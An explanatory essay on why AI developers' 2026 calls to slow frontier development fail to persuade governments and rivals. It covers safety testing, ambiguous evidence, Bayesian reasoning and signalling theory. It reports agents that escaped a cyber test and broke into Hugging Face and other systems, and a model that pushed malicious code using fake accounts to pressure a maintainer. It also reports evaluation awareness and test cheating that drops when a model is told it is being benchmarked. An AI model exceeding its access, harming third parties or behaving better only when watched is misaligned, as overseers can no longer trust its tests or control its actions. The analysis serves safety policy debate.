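# Why a cautious AI developer struggles to persuade governments and rivals to slow down when the safety evidence is ambiguous

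## What a cautious AI developer asks for, and from whom

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's law on frontier AI covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), and it singles out those with annual revenue above $500 million. Few companies qualify, and in late 2026 the biggest American ones are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose AI arm is Google DeepMind; and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's former company xAI. Meta is usually counted with them. Chinese developers are close behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage reposted on the forum LessWrong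 in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

All of these companies are trying to build stronger models, but during 2026 several of them also called for development to slow down. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism through which developers and governments could together slow or temporarily pause the most advanced work (Quartz, 2026). On September 12, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Within nine hours, Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed its direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Pacing", the term that caught on, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and Amodei stated explicitly that it does not mean halting.

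AI developers repeated their requests in more detail on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible American law with risk assessments, audits, a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI, and embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside a company). The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

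The request has achieved little given how powerful its backers are, partly because the evidence is ambiguous. The developers have test results and incidents that are consistent with their models being dangerous, but also with their not being dangerous. Better evidence would remove only some of the difficulty, and what the developers are asking people to do helps explain why.

### What "slowing down" can mean

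*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses "slowing down" to mean a general drop in the speed of progress, shifting people and money away from the riskier kinds of work, or halting a category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. The options inside a single company are more concrete, and they differ widely in how much they slow development.

The mildest restraint is to delay a model's release or withhold it altogether. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Withholding such a model keeps it away from criminals but does little to slow frontier development, because the company can still use it internally, including to write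 code and run experiments for the next model. A further restraint therefore limits internal use. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on stronger successors. Amodei's proposed law would make that wait 60 to 90 days.

A developer can also pause training. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026 after a security breach by its own AI agents. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them has the model) and to improve its alignment, which is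 roughly how reliably it does what its developers intend.

Finally, a developer can keep training but put less computing power into it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing developers, divides a company's computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Computing power taken from capability research therefore goes to one or both of the others. In Gan's baseline, a company that uses half its computing power for capability research takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving that share lengthens the time to 22.1 months rather than doubling it, so a company could honestly promise to "halve our research effort" and delay this progress by only about four months. The delay is short because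 Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability, and that the company's total computing power doubles every six months, so a slower company has more chips at each later stage. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

### How developers test for danger

Developers mostly look for danger before release, using three kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do by setting it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and counting its successes. An alignment test examines how a model behaves when cheating or exceeding its permissions would help it finish a job. For some dangers, developers can run a human trial to measure how much a model helps people, for instance whether it helps novices get further in laboratory work relevant to a biological weapon. They randomly split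 volunteers into two groups, give only one group the model, and compare the results on harmless stand-in tasks. Tests sometimes also produce behaviour their designers did not want. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their sealed test setting. To raise their score, they went online and got into the systems of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs.

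A safeguard is a measure that keeps a dangerous ability from doing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, screen questions and answers with automatic filters, monitor agents while they work, restrict who may use a model, and guard the weights against theft. Whether a model is too dangerous to release therefore depends on both its abilities and how well its safeguards hold, and a listener may accept the developer's view of one but doubt its view of the other. The Hugging Face breach shows how widely such judgments can differ, and the facts do not settle which one is right. Amodei concedes that the breach is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could within 6 to 12 months take over the entire internet.

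### Who would have to agree, and what they would lose

Rival companies are the most obvious audience, and they risk losing commercial position if they slow down. American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial. A company in second place also has to worry that if everybody slows by the same amount, it will stay in second place. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed to this incentive for the leaders to broker a slowdown. Olson also discusses businesses that build on cheaper "open" models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the best open models come from Chinese startups. If a slowdown brought restrictions on Chinese models, the businesses building on them would lose a way to save money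 and some protection against the frontier developers.

The developer's own government could impose a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once, but it has to consider the economy and, above all, competition with China. According to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and Olson notes that the mere suggestion of a pause in September made global markets dip. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruling out a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter.

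That remark relies on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its owner dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the argument for racing based on this idea and dispute it. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the likely winner, that arriving first may not bring domination, and that one country's decision to race makes others likelier to race. If they are right, governments overestimate what they would lose by slowing down. But a developer that relies on this reply has to prove a claim about geopolitics as well as the claim about safety it was already struggling to prove.

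Some foreign governments would give up more than others by accepting a limit. China would be accepting one while it is behind. Under Amodei's plan, it would also coordinate on safety while the United States continued to restrict its access to advanced chips. Beijing would probably find that offer unattractive, whatever it thinks of the danger. A country with no frontier developer gives up less because it has no place in the race to lose, and it would still suffer from a catastrophe. That may be partly why the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, could call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, which Hassabis endorsed.

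### Three ways for the request to fail

These audiences turn the developer down for three reasons that people often confuse. A listener may not believe in the danger, may not trust the developer, or may believe the warning and trust the developer but still prefer that somebody else make the sacrifice.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) responds to the June request with disbelief. It says that most "AI doomers" have retreated from predicting extinction to predicting the end of human jobs, and points out that American unemployment stood at 4.3 percent.

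Distrust is a separate matter, and it doesn't require thinking that the developer is lying, because a sincere person can still overrate evidence that favours their company. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did doubt that the June statement was "a genuine call to slow down". In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that, days before the call, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1 trillion. But the investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, thought Amodei was surely sincere and added that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

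The preference that others bear the burden of slowing down is the hardest of the three to argue with, because it can persist even when everyone agrees about the facts. In Gan's model, a catastrophe would destroy every developer's stake, but each developer counts only the damage to its own when deciding how fast to go. With three equal companies, each weighs a third of the extra danger its speed creates but keeps all of the advantage of arriving earlier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the racing view with scores for two countries: 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 to 0 in favour of a country that races while the other holds back. Both countries would do better if both held back than if both raced, but each scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar point about their employers in a petition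 that summer.

Suppose a developer, Alder, sees its newest model copy part of its own code to an outside server in 3 of 400 test runs. Alder asks its rival Birch to join it in postponing the next round of training by three months. Birch refuses for three separate reasons. Its engineers think the model misread an instruction, its managers suspect Alder's motives because Alder's new data centre opens in exactly three months, and its sales team would miss a lucrative launch.

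Suppose Alder lets Birch's engineers rerun the tests, and they come away convinced of the danger. Birch can still suspect Alder's motives, because the new data centre still opens in three months, and the launch is worth as much as before. If Alder instead dispels that suspicion, by showing a mutually accepted auditor that the data centre will play no part in its training plans, Birch considers Alder honest but mistaken and still wants its launch. If a wealthy foundation offers to cover Birch's losses, that removes the cost, but Birch has learned nothing about the danger, and its managers may well wonder who prompted the offer. Even if Alder both convinces Birch of the danger and dispels its suspicion, Birch would still most like to launch while Alder postpones.

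### Why the one asking is also a competitor

The warning about AI comes from companies that are building and selling it, which makes governments and rivals harder to persuade. Anthropic, the most insistent of these companies, began trading on the stock market in November 2026.

Amodei defends this position by arguing that if careful companies abstain, the world either goes without AI's benefits or gets the technology from authoritarian powers. He also argues that a careful company that competes can influence its rivals to act more responsibly, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in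 the practice. Amodei admits there is a tension, because the leading company has the most influence, but a company that pushes to stay in the lead speeds up the whole field.

One objection is that a company that believes its own warnings should stop. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon gave this reason for leaving the company, writing of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's account of the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, but maintained that Anthropic was trying its best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the Race to the Top, arguing that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example, and that the racing is part of the example others follow. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting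 group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, with negotiations to follow.

The opposite complaint is that the developer wants to stop everybody else. Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to protect itself from competition. The argument is that a giant with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but the many small firms that customise models for business use cannot. Karpf (2026), who is much friendlier to regulation, makes a similar criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but objects that every proposal on the list benefits Anthropic and can be revised once it gets in Anthropic's way.

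The two camps agree on little, but both want restraint before anyone else has agreed to it. Lifland wants the pause to come before a deal with China. In September Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show the effort to be a bid for regulatory capture. Amodei has so far responded with the 14-day wait and the six-week delay, while stating flatly that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Neither critic considered this enough. Lifland replied that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown, and Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture.

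## Judging what the safety evidence shows, and to whom

Birch's engineers thought Alder's model had misread an instruction, but 3 odd runs out of 400 don't rule out either that or an attempted escape. Ambiguous evidence like this can still be informative. The usual measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. If 30 percent of dangerous models would produce a result like Alder's, and 10 percent of harmless ones would, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 is no reason to change one's view of the danger, and a ratio below 1 is a reason to worry less.

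Nobody has run the same test on a thousand dangerous models and a thousand harmless ones, so the percentage of each that would produce a given result is a matter of judgement. Two competent people can look at the same result and disagree about the ratio of those percentages before they consider what to do.

### Why passing a biology test proves so little

The fear in biology is that a model could guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus. The quickest check is to give the model written questions about laboratory work. While models still failed these questions, a developer could argue that the risk was low, because a model that couldn't answer them was unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the work.

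The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, drew on tests of more than 30 models. It put them far ahead of PhD-level experts in parts of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It said it can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that the results do not make a strong argument that the risk is high either.

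An example with invented numbers shows how a test can become less informative as models improve. Suppose 99 percent of models that could guide a novice would pass the test. When only 20 percent of harmless models could pass, a dangerous model was about 5 times as likely to pass as a harmless one, a likelihood ratio of about 5. Once nearly every new model has absorbed the textbooks and 90 percent of harmless models pass, the ratio falls to 1.1. Evaluators then learn almost nothing from a pass about whether a model is dangerous, even though the test is just as hard and the models are more capable.

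### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far of whether information from AI models gives novices practical skill. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The volunteers spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

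Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. Participants got goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

The main measure was completion of the three central tasks, which 4 of 77 people managed with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 of 76 managed without it (6.6 percent). This is only mildly good news about the models of mid-2025, because hardly anyone in either group succeeded. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds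 of success.

That figure allows a rough likelihood ratio. If AI doubled a novice's odds, a trial like this would still find no significant effect about 64 percent of the time. If AI did nothing, the trial would give that result at least 95 percent of the time, by the usual statistical standard. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.67, so the null result should reduce anyone's belief in a doubling only a little. The AI group did slightly worse, which lowers the ratio somewhat. The trial is better evidence against a larger effect. For a tripling of the odds, which it had a 73 percent chance of detecting, the same calculation gives about 0.28.

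Other results from the same laboratory lean the opposite way. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the others, which fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. But the people using AI thought less of it as the weeks went by, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

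So people can quote the trial accurately to support what they already believe, citing 5.2 against 6.6 percent if they think the danger is overblown, or 21 steps out of 22 if they are worried.

The models in the trial were also old by the time the results came out. The volunteers started with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before the end. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Opus 4 was nine months old and Opus 4.1 was six. They warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier. That same month, Anthropic, which had supported an extensive wet-lab trial, also complained that more powerful models are out by the time such studies finish. A larger trial would produce clearer results but would probably take even longer.

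### Stricter safeguards without proof

Anthropic had faced the biology question in May 2025, before that trial began, and acted without an answer. The company sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It released two models together that month, putting the smaller one, Claude Sonnet 4, under its ordinary Level 2 protections and Claude Opus 4 under the stricter Level 3. Anthropic said in the announcement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the Level 3 protections. Under its policy, the stricter level applied if a model had reached a capability threshold (a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards) or if Anthropic could not yet show that the model was far enough below it.

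The new protections included filters that scan conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would use some extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. It reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if further tests cleared the model. By February 2026 it judged that the burden of the whole package had been reasonable.

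The decision was easier than slowing down because it required little sacrifice, could be reversed, affected only Anthropic's own product, and needed no outside agreement. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a capability threshold would also give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments. Instead, it found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", and it concedes that its own uncertainty makes for "a weak external case".

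### Models that suspect a test

Misalignment testers want to know what a model would do when the consequences are real, but the model may behave differently if it thinks they are not. AISI ran into this problem in July 2026, when it set Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted.

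In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built replications to study the case. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated and part of the exercise, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that the attack would harm real people. These findings weaken the innocent explanation, which is that the model took its surroundings for a simulation and may not be dangerous outside one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that can wrongly conclude that its victims are simulated is not much safer than one that is indifferent to harming real people.

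Good behaviour is ambiguous evidence too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. The danger has shrunk if training explains the improvement, but it may be just as large and harder to see if awareness does.

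AI models now commonly show awareness that they may be being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, reports results from its tests of models before release. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, a figure reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that considers this question may not conclude that it is being tested, or behave better if it does. Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect in its own audit. It looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found them in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or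 no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit.

Two small studies suggest that the discount could go either way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when one added line told it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. Testers who saw only the 7 percent would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats.

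OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for, whether or not this was true, substantially raised or lowered its score. That may reconcile the two studies, because peralice's added line revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence. If so, a developer may overstate the danger when it shows a government a bad test result and understate it when it shows a good one, and it can't say by how much until someone measures the gap for that model.

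### Why the same evidence moves a developer and not a government

Even if everyone agreed about the likelihood ratio, they could still disagree about what to do. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 10 percent probability that its new model is seriously dangerous, and the government thinks the probability is 1 percent. Both then see Alder's 3 odd runs and accept a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that slowing down is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 10 percent.

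Under Bayes' theorem, the updated odds are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Alder's 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is 3 chances in 12, or 25 percent. The government's 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99, which become 3 to 99, or about 3 percent. Alder should now slow down, but the government should not ask anybody to. To reach 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, the government would need a likelihood ratio of 99 divided by 9, or 11.

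Alder could look for more evidence. If it found further results, each with a ratio of 3 and each independent of the others, the two would move like this:

| Independent results | Alder's probability | Government's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 25% | 3% |
| 2 | 50% | 8% |
| 3 | 75% | 21% |
| 4 | 90% | 45% |

The government crosses the threshold at the third result. Until then, the gap between it and Alder grows from 9 percentage points to 54, although both are reasoning correctly from the same facts. The government must look obstinate to Alder, while Alder seems to the government to be panicking.

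The table relies heavily on the tests being independent. Running the same test again mostly shows that the first result was not a fluke. It does little to rule out that the test confuses harmless models, and four tests with the same flaw may be worth barely more than one. Alder needs further results that an innocent explanation of the first result would not also explain.

The 10 percent line is itself open to dispute. Slowing down is worthwhile when the probability of danger, multiplied by the loss that slowing would prevent, exceeds the loss that slowing would cause. Suppose slowing would lose 1 unit of value, a disaster would lose 50, and slowing would prevent a fifth of the disaster's loss. Slowing would then save 10 units if the danger is real, so it is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 10 percent.

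If the government counts the cost as 2 units, because it worries about the stock market and China as well as Alder's sales, its threshold for slowing down rises to 20 percent, and it needs a likelihood ratio of about 25. If it also believes that foreign developers would continue anyway, so that slowing down would prevent only a tenth of the loss, its threshold rises to 40 percent and it needs a ratio of 66. It would then refuse even if it accepted Alder's figure of 25 percent. Better safety evidence would do little to persuade it, because most of the disagreement is about economics and geopolitics.

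Disagreement about the size of the loss can also favour caution. A government responsible for everyone a disaster might hurt could put the loss at 250 units instead of 50. If slowing down still meant giving up the original amount, the government's threshold for doing so would be 2 percent, and the 3 percent probability it reached after a single result would be enough to justify slowing down.

The calculation also shows why Anthropic could adopt stricter safeguards in May 2025 on evidence that would not have justified a slowdown. A small probability of danger is enough to justify a precaution with few drawbacks. The timing of a pause matters too, because it affects how much of the loss the pause would prevent. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly. He compares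 studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. On his view, a pause then would have prevented almost none of the loss, however large the loss. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, so on his view a pause is now worth requesting.

### What the Hugging Face breach changed

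After escaping their cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into firms including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and none of the break-ins improved their scores.

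*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident". *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, not one or two as first thought. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

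The breach moved people whom test results had not. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reports. Amodei names it as one of two things that convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly. (The other was the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors.)

One reason is that a test result is a forecast. It is alarming only to someone who believes the model would behave the same way where it could do damage, and the evidence about test awareness gives plenty of grounds to doubt that. After July, nobody had to make that assumption about this kind of behaviour, because agents had broken into a real company's systems. Nor did anyone have to rely on OpenAI's word that a break-in had occurred, because Hugging Face had disclosed one on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced that its agents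 were behind it.

Some of the change, though, probably came from greater attention. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise this had happened or understand what it meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI therefore had much of the relevant evidence more than a month before the break-in, but it was an odd observation that somebody could reasonably have attributed to a system fault. A vivid event makes people act on such observations, but it can also make them overreact, because the strength of their feelings is a poor guide to how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another.

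How much the breach should persuade a calm observer depends on what else could explain it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, under the heading "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", insists on separating what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. OpenAI's later findings give that reading some support. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A sceptic can fairly attribute the episode to a company giving very persistent software some possibly unsolvable problems and containing it poorly.

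Amodei answers that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. AISI, a government tester, also had one with Mythos 5. Together, these cases make it hard to blame one company's carelessness. They are not fully independent, though, because the testers in both the OpenAI and AISI cases had deliberately loosened the safeguards. The incidents are good evidence of how capable agents behave behind weak barriers, which matters a great deal to companies that run such agents internally, but weaker evidence about the products customers use.

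Both organisations responded by restricting their own work. OpenAI paused training and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Knowing that their own barriers had failed was enough for both organisations to act, without settling whether the models were dangerous in general.

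### When outsiders are right to doubt

A government can understand the safety evidence, be willing to act on it, and still have good reason not to slow down. In the worked example, the government started at a 1 percent probability of danger, gave the evidence its full weight, arrived at 3 percent and declined. If it slowed development every time it found itself at 3 percent, it would order about 33 needless slowdowns for each one that met a real danger. Under the example's original assumptions, those 34 slowdowns would lose 34 units and prevent the loss of 10.

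Either figure, the government's starting point of 1 percent or Alder's 10 percent, could be badly wrong, but there is reason to suspect that the people raising an alarm have set theirs too high. If five companies build similar models and test them imperfectly, the one that calls for a slowdown will tend to be the one whose tests happened to give the worst results. An outsider who hears only from that company should assume the risk is somewhat lower than the company estimates, even if everyone there is honest and competent.

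Experts face this problem too. Before the laboratory trial, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted on average that 12 percent of novices would complete the central tasks without AI and 27 percent would with it. In the trial, AI made no measurable difference to the success rate. A layperson who assumed that laboratory work is hard and chatbots are overrated would have made a more accurate prediction. That assumption may not hold for the models of late 2026, which are far more capable, but the trial is a fair reason not to treat an expert forecast as a result.

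False alarms also do harm. Filters for weapons research will sometimes block a legitimate biologist, and a general slowdown would delay whatever good the technology does. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a needless year of delay would lead to a great many deaths. A developer that cites those benefits as its reason for building AI must also count them when it asks others to wait.

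The sceptics' argument works only against expensive requests. A government that has raised its estimate from 1 to 3 percent has three times as much reason to pay for precautions such as better tests and tighter security, and some that weren't worth the money at 1 percent will be at 3. Doubt doesn't justify staying at 1 percent either. An official would be wrong to dismiss Alder's result because it proves nothing, just as Alder would be wrong to treat it as proof. More conclusive evidence may also be out of date by the time it arrives. The laboratory trial took eight weeks to run and another six months to publish, and by then its subjects would no longer have chosen to use the models it described.

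## Making a warning believable when the speaker has an interest

Few outsiders can rerun a developer's tests, so when Alder warns a government about its new model, officials mostly have to decide how far to trust Alder, which sells AI and might profit from whatever they do next. Economists have studied this problem for decades, using examples such as job applicants, salesmen and company managers. Their models give fairly exact conditions under which a listener can believe a speaker who has an interest in the outcome.

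### When words cost nothing

A statement is cheap talk if making it has the same direct consequences for the speaker whether or not it is true. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows something a receiver does not and sends a message, after which the receiver takes an action that affects them both. If the two want different things, the receiver cannot rely on an exact report. The best the sender can do is divide the range of possibilities into bands and reveal which band the truth lies in. Messages convey more when the two parties' interests are closer.

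Suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and the government wants the strictness of its rules to match the danger. Alder wants rules 10 points stricter than that, because they would hurt its rivals more than itself. If officials believed Alder's danger figures, Alder would add 10 to each one, and officials would learn to discount them.

Alder can credibly reveal only whether the danger is above or below 30. Officials set the rules at the middle of the band Alder reports, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high." When the danger is exactly 30, Alder wants rules at 40, which is equally far from both. It prefers 15 when the danger is lower and 65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. But "high" covers everything from 30 to 100. If Alder wanted rules 25 points stricter than the government did, officials could learn nothing from what it said.

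Amodei's forecast that AI agents could soon take over the internet is cheap talk in this sense, however sincere it is, because a false forecast would have been just as easy to publish. His reputation may suffer later if he is wrong. But he made the forecast to change what people do, and if they act, nobody will be able to tell whether it would have come true.

### How much a sincere warning has to cost

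A costly signal is an action that would not be worth taking for someone who did not believe what it conveys. The classic account, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), describes an employer who cannot tell in advance which applicants will produce 2 units of value and which will produce 1. Each unit of education costs the better workers 0.5 and the others 1. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the required amount is between 1 and 2 units, only the better workers find it worth getting, so the employer's rule is accurate even if they learned nothing useful. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice, and the employer could not use it to tell them apart.

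Sincere and insincere developers can differ in how much they gain from being believed, rather than in what they must give up to be believed. Suppose any developer whose warning is believed gains 2 from publicity and helpful rules. A sincere developer, which thinks the danger is real, gains 3 more because the warning averts the danger. Both kinds must first give something up to be believed.

| Cost of the action | Insincere developer's net gain | Sincere developer's net gain | Who takes it |
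|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | Both |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | Both |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | Only the sincere |
| 6 | −4 | −1 | Neither |

Only an action that costs between 2 and 5 distinguishes a sincere developer from an insincere one. A press release costs too little, because an insincere developer would issue one too. Shutting down the company costs too much even for a sincere developer.

That range shrinks when the government is unlikely to act. If officials who believe the warning would act on it only a third of the time, the sincere developer's additional gain drops from 3 to 1, and the sacrifice has to be between 2 and 3. A developer facing a government that puts the economy first may therefore find that no sacrifice large enough to be convincing is worth making.

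Officials also have to guess what an insincere developer stands to gain. Suppose one insincere developer in five is about to sell shares and would earn 4 from the attention. Every sincere developer would then take an action costing 3, and so would a fifth of the insincere ones. A sincere developer is therefore five times as likely to take the action as an insincere one, so the action is useful evidence of sincerity but well short of proof.

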